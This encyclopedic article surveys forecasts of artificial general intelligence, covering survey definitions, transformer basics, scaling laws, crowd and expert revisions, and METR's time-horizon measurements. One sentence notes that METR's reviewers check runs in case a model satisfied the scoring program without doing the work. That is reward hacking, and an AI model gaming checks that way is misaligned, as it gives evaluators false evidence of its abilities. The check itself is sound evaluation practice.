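# Timelines to artificial general intelligence and the expectation of new architectures

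## What general AI, an architecture and a timeline are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Published timelines differ by decades, and much of the disagreement concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting text. Some forecasters expect these models to become AGI as companies make them larger and train them better. Others think somebody must first invent a different kind of system, often called a new architecture. Many of them still expect AGI fairly soon, because new designs have advanced AI before. These views are hard to compare because forecasters are often dating different events, and "new architecture" can mean anything from a change in how a network's parts are connected to an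 entirely new design.

### The definition moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at six leading venues. The researchers asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked others when the same would be true of every occupation, which they called "full automation of labour". Both groups were told to judge what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

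An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts is therefore hard to read as a belief about technology. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they suggest some possible explanations. Only the first question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Some respondents may also have pictured adoption, though the survey's wording excluded it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, similarly describes full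 automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The survey's 2047 estimate combines these two quite different answers with equal weight.

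The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could be unable to wire a house, and it could cost more than the people it outperforms, which the definition of high-level machine intelligence does not allow. Both differences make this AGI a lower bar than high-level machine intelligence, yet the panel's median expert answered 2050, slightly later than the survey's date, so the forecast evidently also depends on who is asked.

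The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the word AGI with narrower milestones, as it explained in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Two of them recur throughout the debate. The first, the Automated Coder, concerns only programming at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The second, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. The group specifies in its model that such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. When the AI Futures Project writes "AGI" on its charts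 of past forecasts, it means TED-AI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster. The group's forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. A deliberate slowdown would therefore make TED-AI arrive later than forecast.

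Even forecasts that share a label may not be comparable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", the abbreviation that AI Impacts uses for its 2047 milestone. But in the 2030 forecast, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and a different group of people answered.

### How a language model processes a sentence

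A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Without that function, many layers could do no more than one. The network finally outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. People design the architecture, which is the set of operations the network performs and how information flows between them, while training sets the weights.

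In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing," a network must use the plural "keys", four words before "cabinet", to predict "are" instead of "is".

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, processes the sentence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, a vector called the cell state. At each token it computes three sets of values between 0 and 1, called gates. The forget gate multiplies the old memory to set how much of it survives, the input gate sets how much new information enters, and the output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network can use at that step. The cell state has to record at "keys" that the subject is plural and keep that information through the updates at "to", "the", "old" and "cabinet". This is easy over seven words, but over several pages everything that may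 matter later has to fit into a vector of the same size. LSTMs are also slow to train, because the calculation for the hundredth token cannot start before the ninety-ninth is finished, and modern chips get their speed from doing many calculations at once.

The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, replaces the running memory with a vector for every token. Each position can draw directly on the others through an operation called attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares the query at "cabinet" with the key of every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector at "cabinet". The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query of i, k is the key of j and d is the number of entries in each. If the query at "cabinet"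 matches the key at "keys", the information that "keys" is plural reaches "cabinet" in one step, even if they are a thousand words apart. A language model repeats this in dozens of layers, with ordinary network layers in between.

During training, the transformer processes all positions of a text in parallel, which suits the chips. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The trained model also still generates text one token at a time.

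### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that comes next. They measure the model's error by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, on that token, while a probability of one would give a loss of zero. Nobody has to label the text, because the right token is always the one that comes next in it.

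Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards further trains a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution, code that must pass tests, or a proof in a formal language. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the checker marks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely. Pretraining trains a model to predict text that people have written, but because this later stage rewards any method that passes the check, it can strengthen methods that no human ever wrote down. Forecasters disagree about how widely it can be applied, because it needs a checker, which is usually available for a bug fix but not for choosing a good research question.

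Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning changes the architecture. The same transformer can continue text fluently after pretraining and solve hard mathematical problems after reinforcement learning.

### The scaling law

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation, and a short formula describes the curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the part of the text that nobody could predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates E at 1.9 for its web text, so even a perfect predictor would typically give the true next token a probability of only about 15%. The coefficient A sets the size of the remaining, avoidable loss for a given amount of computation, and the exponent a sets how fast that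 loss shrinks as computation grows. The measured exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer, so ten times the computation removes about 19% of the avoidable loss. For an LSTM it was 0.067, so the same increase removes about 14%.

An innovation that lowers A shifts the whole curve down. If it divides A by k and leaves E and a unchanged, solving the formula for C shows that the computation needed to reach any given loss falls by a factor of k^(1/a). Because a is so small, slight reductions in A save a lot of computation. With the transformer's exponent, cutting A by 6% halves the computation needed, both for a university group and for a leading company.

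An innovation that raises a makes the curve steeper, so it saves more computation at larger budgets. The saving grows in proportion to C raised to the power 1 − (old a ÷ new a). With the two measured exponents that power is 0.28, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. The fitted LSTM curve has the lower A, and the two curves cross at roughly 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would do better. Gundlach and colleagues began their fits at 10^16 operations, and their transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so both the crossing point and any use of their exponents for today's largest models are extrapolations. The pattern still matters for forecasts, because an innovation that improves the exponent can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in the small experiments where researchers try out new ideas.

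The formula covers only pretraining loss. It does not account for what reinforcement learning adds afterwards or specify a loss at which a model would count as AGI.

### What people mean by "a new architecture"

Commentators use the phrase for changes of very different size.

| Kind of change | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | The operations inside the network and the connections between them | The transformer in place of the LSTM |
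| Training method | The way the weights get their values | Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, applied to a pretrained transformer |
| Added component | Something outside the network that it can use | A store of notes that a model writes in one task and searches in the next |
| Paradigm | Architecture, training method and data together | Networks that learn from data, in place of the hand-written rules of 1980s expert systems |

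Strictly speaking, only a change to the network's design produces a new architecture, and even then it can be unclear whether a change counts. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which replace one large block of weights in a layer with many smaller blocks and send each token through only a few of them. This is a new design, but the models are still transformers, so it is accurate to say either that the architecture has changed since 2017 or that it has not.

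Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after a model's release, shows why the distinction matters for timelines. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names its absence as one of two especially plausible limitations of present systems; the other is their need for far more data than people require. He suggests that models might partly compensate by managing very large file systems, which are an added component, and by having their weights updated regularly, which is a matter of training. Someone else may believe that only a new paradigm can deliver the same ability. Both could say that AGI "needs a new architecture for continual learning" while predicting very different amounts of work. A company can attach a component to a model it already has, but a new paradigm has to catch up with years of accumulated engineering before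 it is competitive.

### How to read a forecast

A useful timeline gives probabilities by date. At the end of 2025 Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The median, mid-2032, means that he thought it as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never, not that he expected it in that year. He spread 40% of his probability over the five years between the first two dates, or 8 percentage points a year, and another 40% over the more than fifty years between the last two, or less than one point a year. The median alone omits the 10% chance of arrival within eighteen months and the equal chance that it would take more than half a century.

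Two people can also have similar medians but disagree about the long tail, as Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly did. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone, in the same post, was 2030, only about two years earlier than Lifland's. But he gave just a 6% chance that AGI would still be missing in 2050, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would be missing in 2085.

Some median dates for AGI are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that this happens, the experts gave 2039 as the 25% date, 2050 as the median and 2065 as the 75% date. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. The estimate is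 rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but reporting that "experts say 2050" puts the even-odds date several years too early.

Each respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That average could arise because everyone thought arrival by then unlikely, or because a tenth were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. For full automation of labour, the 10% date is 2037. The two wordings are therefore ten years apart at the 10% level, compared with 69 at the median, so a government worried about early arrival would find much less disagreement in the survey than its headline dates imply.

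## How forecasts of general AI have moved since 2020

### Surveys of researchers

Researchers' forecasts hardly moved in the years before 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, meaning machines that could together do nearly all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The date in a similar 2016 survey was 2058. But when some of the 2016 respondents were surveyed again, their group's date moved from 2062 to 2076.

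AI Impacts ran a survey in 2022 and got 738 responses. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060 and of full automation of labour by 2164. In the next survey, in October 2023, those dates were 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so a change of wording cannot explain the shift. The obvious candidate explanations are OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

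Measured from the year of each survey, the expected wait for machine intelligence fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93. Both shrank by a little over a third. The date for full automation moved by 48 years and the date for machine intelligence by only 13 because the wait for full automation was much longer to begin with. In both years, wording the question in terms of labour seems to have lengthened people's forecasts by a factor of nearly four.

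There is reason to trust changes between surveys more than the dates themselves, because if the wording and method stay fixed, the distortions they cause affect both surveys and partly cancel out in the comparison. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as much as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. The analysts' choices matter too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning a few answers per person into one curve for everybody takes several judgement calls.

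In December 2024, another survey questioned more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That is seven years later than the date the 2023 respondents gave for machines that beat people at every task. The surveys had different respondents, but many researchers seem not to base their AGI date on when they expect AI to reach earlier milestones.

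The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a fixed panel instead of a new sample each time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make forecasts every month. In the April and May 2026 round, the median forecast for AGI in non-physical work was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, both assuming it arrives this century. The same round asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Experts and superforecasters therefore expected about twenty years to pass between AI reaching that level in software and AI outperforming good professionals at nearly all other desk work.

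The Forecasting Research Institute revised its launch report for the LEAP panel after a blogger who writes as titotal pointed out an error, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The error concerned a question that asked panellists to predict a later judgement by the panel itself. The AGI question is framed in a similar way. It depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so each answer reflects what a panellist believes about both AI and the other panellists.

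### The forecasting crowd

Metaculus, a website where anybody can register a forecast, holds the longest continuous record. In August 2020 Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when somebody would publicly announce a single system that meets four conditions. The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions from many academic fields, solve interview-style programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The prediction market Manifold has copied these rules for its own version of the question. A system might meet all four conditions and still be unable to hold most jobs, or it might be able to do every office job but fail because it has no robot to assemble the car.

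Accounts of where the crowd started disagree. Sarma and colleagues describe a fall from about 50 years away to five. A figure of 2032 for late 2020 also circulates, but it may belong to an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which Anthony (2020) had opened that January. From 2022 the record is firmer. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the median just after GPT-4 and a year earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives it for the month before ChatGPT, and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the question page from March 2026. Together with other copies of the Metaculus page, they produce this series:

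| Date of reading | Median | Notable releases since the previous reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | PaLM (Google), Gato (DeepMind) | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 (OpenAI) | The Decoder |
| Probably early 2025 | April 2030 | o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models | Metaculus |
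| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (Anthropic) | Longterm Wiki |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Metaculus |

The crowd brought its date forward by 26 years in about twelve months, but 17 years of that shift came before ChatGPT's release. A commenter on *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, a post from March 2023, also placed the steepest fall in early 2022. Another thought that PaLM, Gato and similar models could explain a fall that began in February 2022 or later, but saw it begin in December 2021 and could not explain why. The general public barely noticed these models, which were research results. They do not seem to have influenced many AI researchers much either, since respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey still gave 2060.

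Other forecasters at the time also expected AGI much later than the crowd did. In a tournament that ended shortly before ChatGPT's release, 32 to 34 superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI", and 23 or 24 experts gave 2046. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a very capable person who could consult experts.

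After GPT-4, the Metaculus median forecast stayed near 2031 until the end of 2024. It then fell by about a year, rose to 2033 during 2025, and by late 2026 had returned to within two weeks of its early 2025 value.

In early 2025 the crowd forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before October 2026, 50% before April 2030 and 75% before April 2038. October 2026 has passed without a system that meets the four conditions. Removing the first 25% and scaling the rest up to 100% moves the median to the old 62.5% point, around 2033. If forecasters had learned only that AGI had not arrived, their median should therefore have moved about three years later. It has instead returned to 2030, which means that other news since early 2025 has, on balance, brought the forecast forward by about three years.

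Crowd forecasts have also been too early. In spring 2023, forecasters expected a weakly general system, the easier milestone, in 2026. By October 2025, they had moved that date to August 2027.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Individuals usually give reasons when they revise a date, and the reasons are often more informative than the date.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That December they moved their forecasts later, mainly because they changed their forecasting model to assume that AI would speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. About three months later they reversed most of that change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from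 early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the milestone they treat as AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier.

By then they had test results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the length of software task that AI could complete was still growing at the fast rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. An update in August 2026 moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. But some news stories that October presented an older date of Kokotajlo's, 2034, as his latest view.

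The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues all said they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather use it without any human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The methods in their post produce dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. METR, which evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and the group calculated that AI's own contribution accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The speed-up surprised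 the group, which in December 2025 had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all of it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also revised its view. Its post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields, was unlikely to come true. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, forecast faster progress than before and acknowledged an underestimate. The writer had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the results were easy and cheap to check, but the true factor appeared to be about twenty.

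Early in 2026 Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, explained why people's timelines had been getting longer, just as programmers using Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors were becoming convinced that coding agents worked. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) moved his own forecast about one year earlier. His forecast is for the full automation of AI research and development, a narrower milestone than AGI. In January he would have been shocked to see it in 2027 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance of a slower course lasting into the mid-2030s, partly because AI agents were doing badly at messy real-world work such as running a café.

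Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, who wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that the world was "around the 90th percentile of my AI timelines from 2021". He apparently meant that in 2021 he had thought it about 90% likely that AI would be less advanced by 2026. He was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and considered its arrival within one to four years consistent with existing trends. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier that year (Hunt 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). He defines AGI demandingly, as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He did not explain why his forecast had changed.

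Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it independently. Their independence is doubtful, because the forecasters watch the same few models, read the same METR charts and read each other. Metaculus lists the November post by Lifland and colleagues among the factors relevant to its AGI question. In April, the AI Futures Project gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner than it did. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed turned out to be wrong, several of these forecasts would have to change together.

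### How past forecasts have scored

None of the AGI forecasts can be marked right yet, but many shorter-range predictions can be checked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey and calls dating such achievements "hard and subjective". The survey's median date for AI that could group previously unknown objects into classes was the middle of 2020, close to the article's date of 2021. The article marks translation at the level of a fluent amateur as not yet achieved, though many users of translation software might disagree.

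Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, graded his own and other people's forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. The table shows some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
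| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
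| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most forecasters did, but he still greatly underestimated it. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

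The apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem by AI came earlier than nearly all forecasters expected. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published what appears to be a solution, found by AI, to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with success in 2026, but the panel must have thought so early a solution very unlikely unless it had concentrated that 60% in the first year or two. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

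Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When a benchmark score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% after another year and a half, while doubling it every six months gives 32%. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

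Not everything has moved faster than forecast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they have been right. Todd's forecast that revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may be too high.

*AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts, even though its authors chose a course of events faster than their own median expectations. In August 2026 they compared the scenario's quantities with the real ones and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its speed, so that twelve months of the scenario take between thirteen and seventeen months in reality. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. They also conceded that the scenario was wrong about China, which had not consolidated its AI companies into one national effort, and about how much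 the public cares about AI, which had scarcely moved on a survey measure.

Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had pulled up the group's earlier average score of 65%. By the group's own estimate, the speed-up that AI gave to AI software research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date. The objection is serious because the whole second half of *AI 2027* depends on that speed-up. Yet by November the group was reading METR's estimate as evidence of an acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but such a large change within months suggests that outsiders cannot reliably measure the most important number in the scenario.

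### Whether accuracy over months supports a date years away

A forecaster who has been right about the last 18 months presumably understands something about how AI improves, and that record deserves some weight. But it is much weaker support for the forecaster's AGI date than a reader might infer from the number of correct predictions.

The predictions in the list are not independent tests, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the length of software tasks all depended largely on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. If one forecaster gave that a 40% chance and another gave it 20%, the trend's continuation should double the odds that the first has the better picture of AI. Anybody who treats the three results as independent will double the odds three times, for an eightfold increase. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts on which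 to check anyone's calibration, and 18 months of results from one trend fall far short of replacing them.

An AGI forecast also depends on how much AI must be able to do to count as AGI, an assumption that scoring short-range predictions cannot test. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agreed on how quickly the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling (every 4 months for Kokotajlo and every 4.5 for Lifland), yet their medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. Kokotajlo had reduced the required task length from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

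Missed predictions can be more informative than successful ones, but only about the beliefs behind them. Someone who expected AGI late because they thought AI would not do original mathematics for decades no longer has that reason for a late date. But FrontierMath reaching 94% doesn't weaken the position of someone who always expected AI to master problems with checkable answers and doubts that it will learn to run a business.

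The expert panel falls between the two. Its median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, with 80% success, in 2030. Todd forecast that AI would manage tasks of about six hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of five to nine hours, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, the panel's date for that milestone was roughly three years too late. Experts who still expect AGI twenty years after the milestone should now say about 2047 instead of 2050. Those who conclude that they have underestimated AI progress in general should also shorten the twenty years, which might move their forecast to the 2030s.

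## The view that scaling present models is enough

Some forecasters expect language models to become AGI through more computation, more reinforcement learning and steady refinements, all of which have worked so far. If they are right, the best forecast comes from measuring how fast the models are improving and extending the trend, without having to guess when an invention will come. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known holder of this view, and Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have worked it out in the most detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the earliest dates from people at Anthropic and OpenAI were 2027 and 2028.

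Their main argument is deep learning's track record. Kokotajlo writes in the same post that for ten years critics have named one limitation after another, and deep learning has overcome them. According to Wiblin, many people in the industry thought in October 2025 that AI agents could not do serious jobs without continual learning or some other major change. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although nobody had made visible progress on the supposed obstacles. The best explanation Wiblin knows of is that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again, making the model less likely to go wrong at each step. Small gains of that kind compound over a long job. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes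 90%.

In Kokotajlo's version of this view, language models only have to become good enough to do AI research. They can then look for whatever is still missing, including a new architecture, so his date for AGI could be right even if AGI turns out not to be a transformer.

Long before language models existed, forecasters were extrapolating the growth of computing power and comparing it with estimates of how much computation a human brain does. On that basis, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, both expected it in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. The result evidently depends a lot on the forecaster's assumptions about the brain. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate results on an actual test, and has relied most on one from METR.

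### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, since an AI agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. It then runs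 the model six times on every task and scores the attempts automatically. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model has satisfied the scoring program without doing the work.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time people need and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/b), so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

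Until mid-2024, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Since then it has doubled about every four months, or grown eightfold a year.

At that speed, the models soon became too capable for METR's tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few long ones. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger set was nearly saturated. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

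METR addressed this in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by using a set of much longer tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the horizon's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. That rate fits the older measurements, since GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and reaching 40 hours about fifteen months later took a little over four doublings.

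METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case, the long tasks would be harder than their timings suggest, and AI would have improved faster than METR estimates.

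Doublings of the time horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while rising from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This exaggerates progress in the part of the trend where models crossed that range, but not the growth since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already over two hours.

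### From task length to an Automated Coder

Extending METR's trend line over time assumes that companies will keep adding computation and researchers at the same rate. Instead of time, the AI Futures Model uses effective compute, which is the computation used to train the leading model multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If a company uses four times the computation, and its methods need a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. The AI Futures Model projects computation, human labour and AI's contribution to research, then uses these to calculate how effective compute will grow. Since August 2026 the modellers have used three methods, which they call anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

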